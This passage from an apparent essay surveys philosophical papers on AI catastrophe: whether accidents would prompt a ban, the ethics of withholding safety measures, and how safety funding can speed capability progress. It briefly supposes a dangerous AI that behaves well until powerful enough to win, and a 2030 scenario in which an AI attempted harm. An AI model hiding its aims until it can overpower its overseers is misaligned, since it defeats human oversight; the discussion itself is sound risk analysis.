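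An accident is more likely to produce a ban if it is large, clearly caused by AI, and hard to blame on a fault that engineers could fix. The paper's examples include the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, and the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which made reactors harder to build although it injured nobody. But cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution kills about seven million, and governments have not banned cars or polluting devices in general. None of the halts or slowdowns in the paper's examples has lasted anywhere near its timescale of thousands of years.

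Three Mile Island suggests that a warning need not involve many deaths, and the paper also accepts that a near-accident might be enough. The people who saved the city in 2030 could publish what the AI had tried to do, which would perhaps provide much of the warning without the casualties. Governments might not act on it, though, since a disaster that never happened is easy to dismiss, especially for companies that profit from AI.

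A warning may also come too late, because AI becomes harder to ban as more businesses and public services adopt it. A small accident today might therefore do more to bring about a ban than a larger one in ten years. This is a reason to value early failures, but equally to seek a ban before any accident happens.

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred find the backfire argument appealing. They think people are likely to become complacent without significant accidents, and unlikely to support a ban unless they can see that AI does harm. But they point out that preventing minor accidents also teaches researchers how to prevent major ones. Their biggest doubt is whether useful warnings will come at all, because a dangerous AI might behave well until it was powerful enough to win. In that case, withholding safety measures would produce no small failure to learn from. They suggest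 that mass unemployment caused by AI might be a better basis for a ban, but accept that allowing such unemployment would also carry serious risks.

Vredenburgh adds that some dangers build up without visible accidents. Before the financial crisis, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so nothing alarmed regulators until the whole system was fragile. If widespread use of AI weakens institutions in the same way, small failures might give no warning, so she recommends testing how well the whole system would withstand a shock.

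Both responses also raise moral objections. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is morally acceptable to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come or may prove unnecessary. Vredenburgh considers a regulator who keeps safety rules weak in the hope of an accident, and says this seems to use the victims as a mere means to help others. If regulators don't intend any accident, she argues, survival depends largely on luck.

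Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that they never proposed causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They want people to be ready to press for a ban when an accident happens. Researchers can do that while working as hard as ever to prevent accidents, and Sterri and Skjelbred think it would be difficult to make a convincing case from an accident after doing nothing to prevent it. But *AI Survival Stories* also says that people who take its strategy seriously may have reason to prefer making companies liable after accidents over requiring a licence before release, partly because liability is less likely to prevent accidents. Choosing liability for that reason would mean accepting more accidents, even if nobody wants them.

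These exchanges are about *AI Survival Stories*, so they apply only indirectly to the rock climber example. Still, they weaken the case for withholding safety measures. People can learn from small failures, but there is little reason to think that each one has close to a 75% chance of ending dangerous development.

### Safety that attracts money

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne come closest to the alignment bonus critique in a brief remark while discussing whether a final disaster is inevitable. They write that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, which will speed up progress and bring the disaster sooner. This could happen even if investors are right that today's systems are safe.

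This is compatible with the claim that safety measures delay failure until AI is more powerful. Suppose each generation normally takes two years, and AI would fail in the second generation, after four years. A safety measure postpones the failure to the fifth generation but attracts enough money to halve the time each generation takes. The failure then comes after five years, only a year later than it would have without the measure, and does eight times as much harm. With slightly more funding, the failure could be both earlier and worse.

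Faster progress also leaves less time to prepare. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if development goes twice as fast, researchers can use the AI systems at each level for safety work for only half as long before stronger ones replace them. They would then reach every later level knowing less about how to make it safe. Extra money for safety research could make up for some of this, but safety may get only a small share. In a full-speed scenario that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a company puts half its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety. If it divided new computing power the same way, capability research would get ten times as much as safety.

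But the same paper shows why an earlier arrival isn't always more dangerous. A model can do harm for as long as it is in use, so slower development lengthens exposure at each level of capability. If a model has a hazard rate of 0.02 a month and stays in use for six months before a stronger one replaces it, the chance of catastrophe is about 11%. Keeping it in use for a year lowers that chance only if what developers learn by going more slowly cuts the average hazard rate below 0.01 a month.
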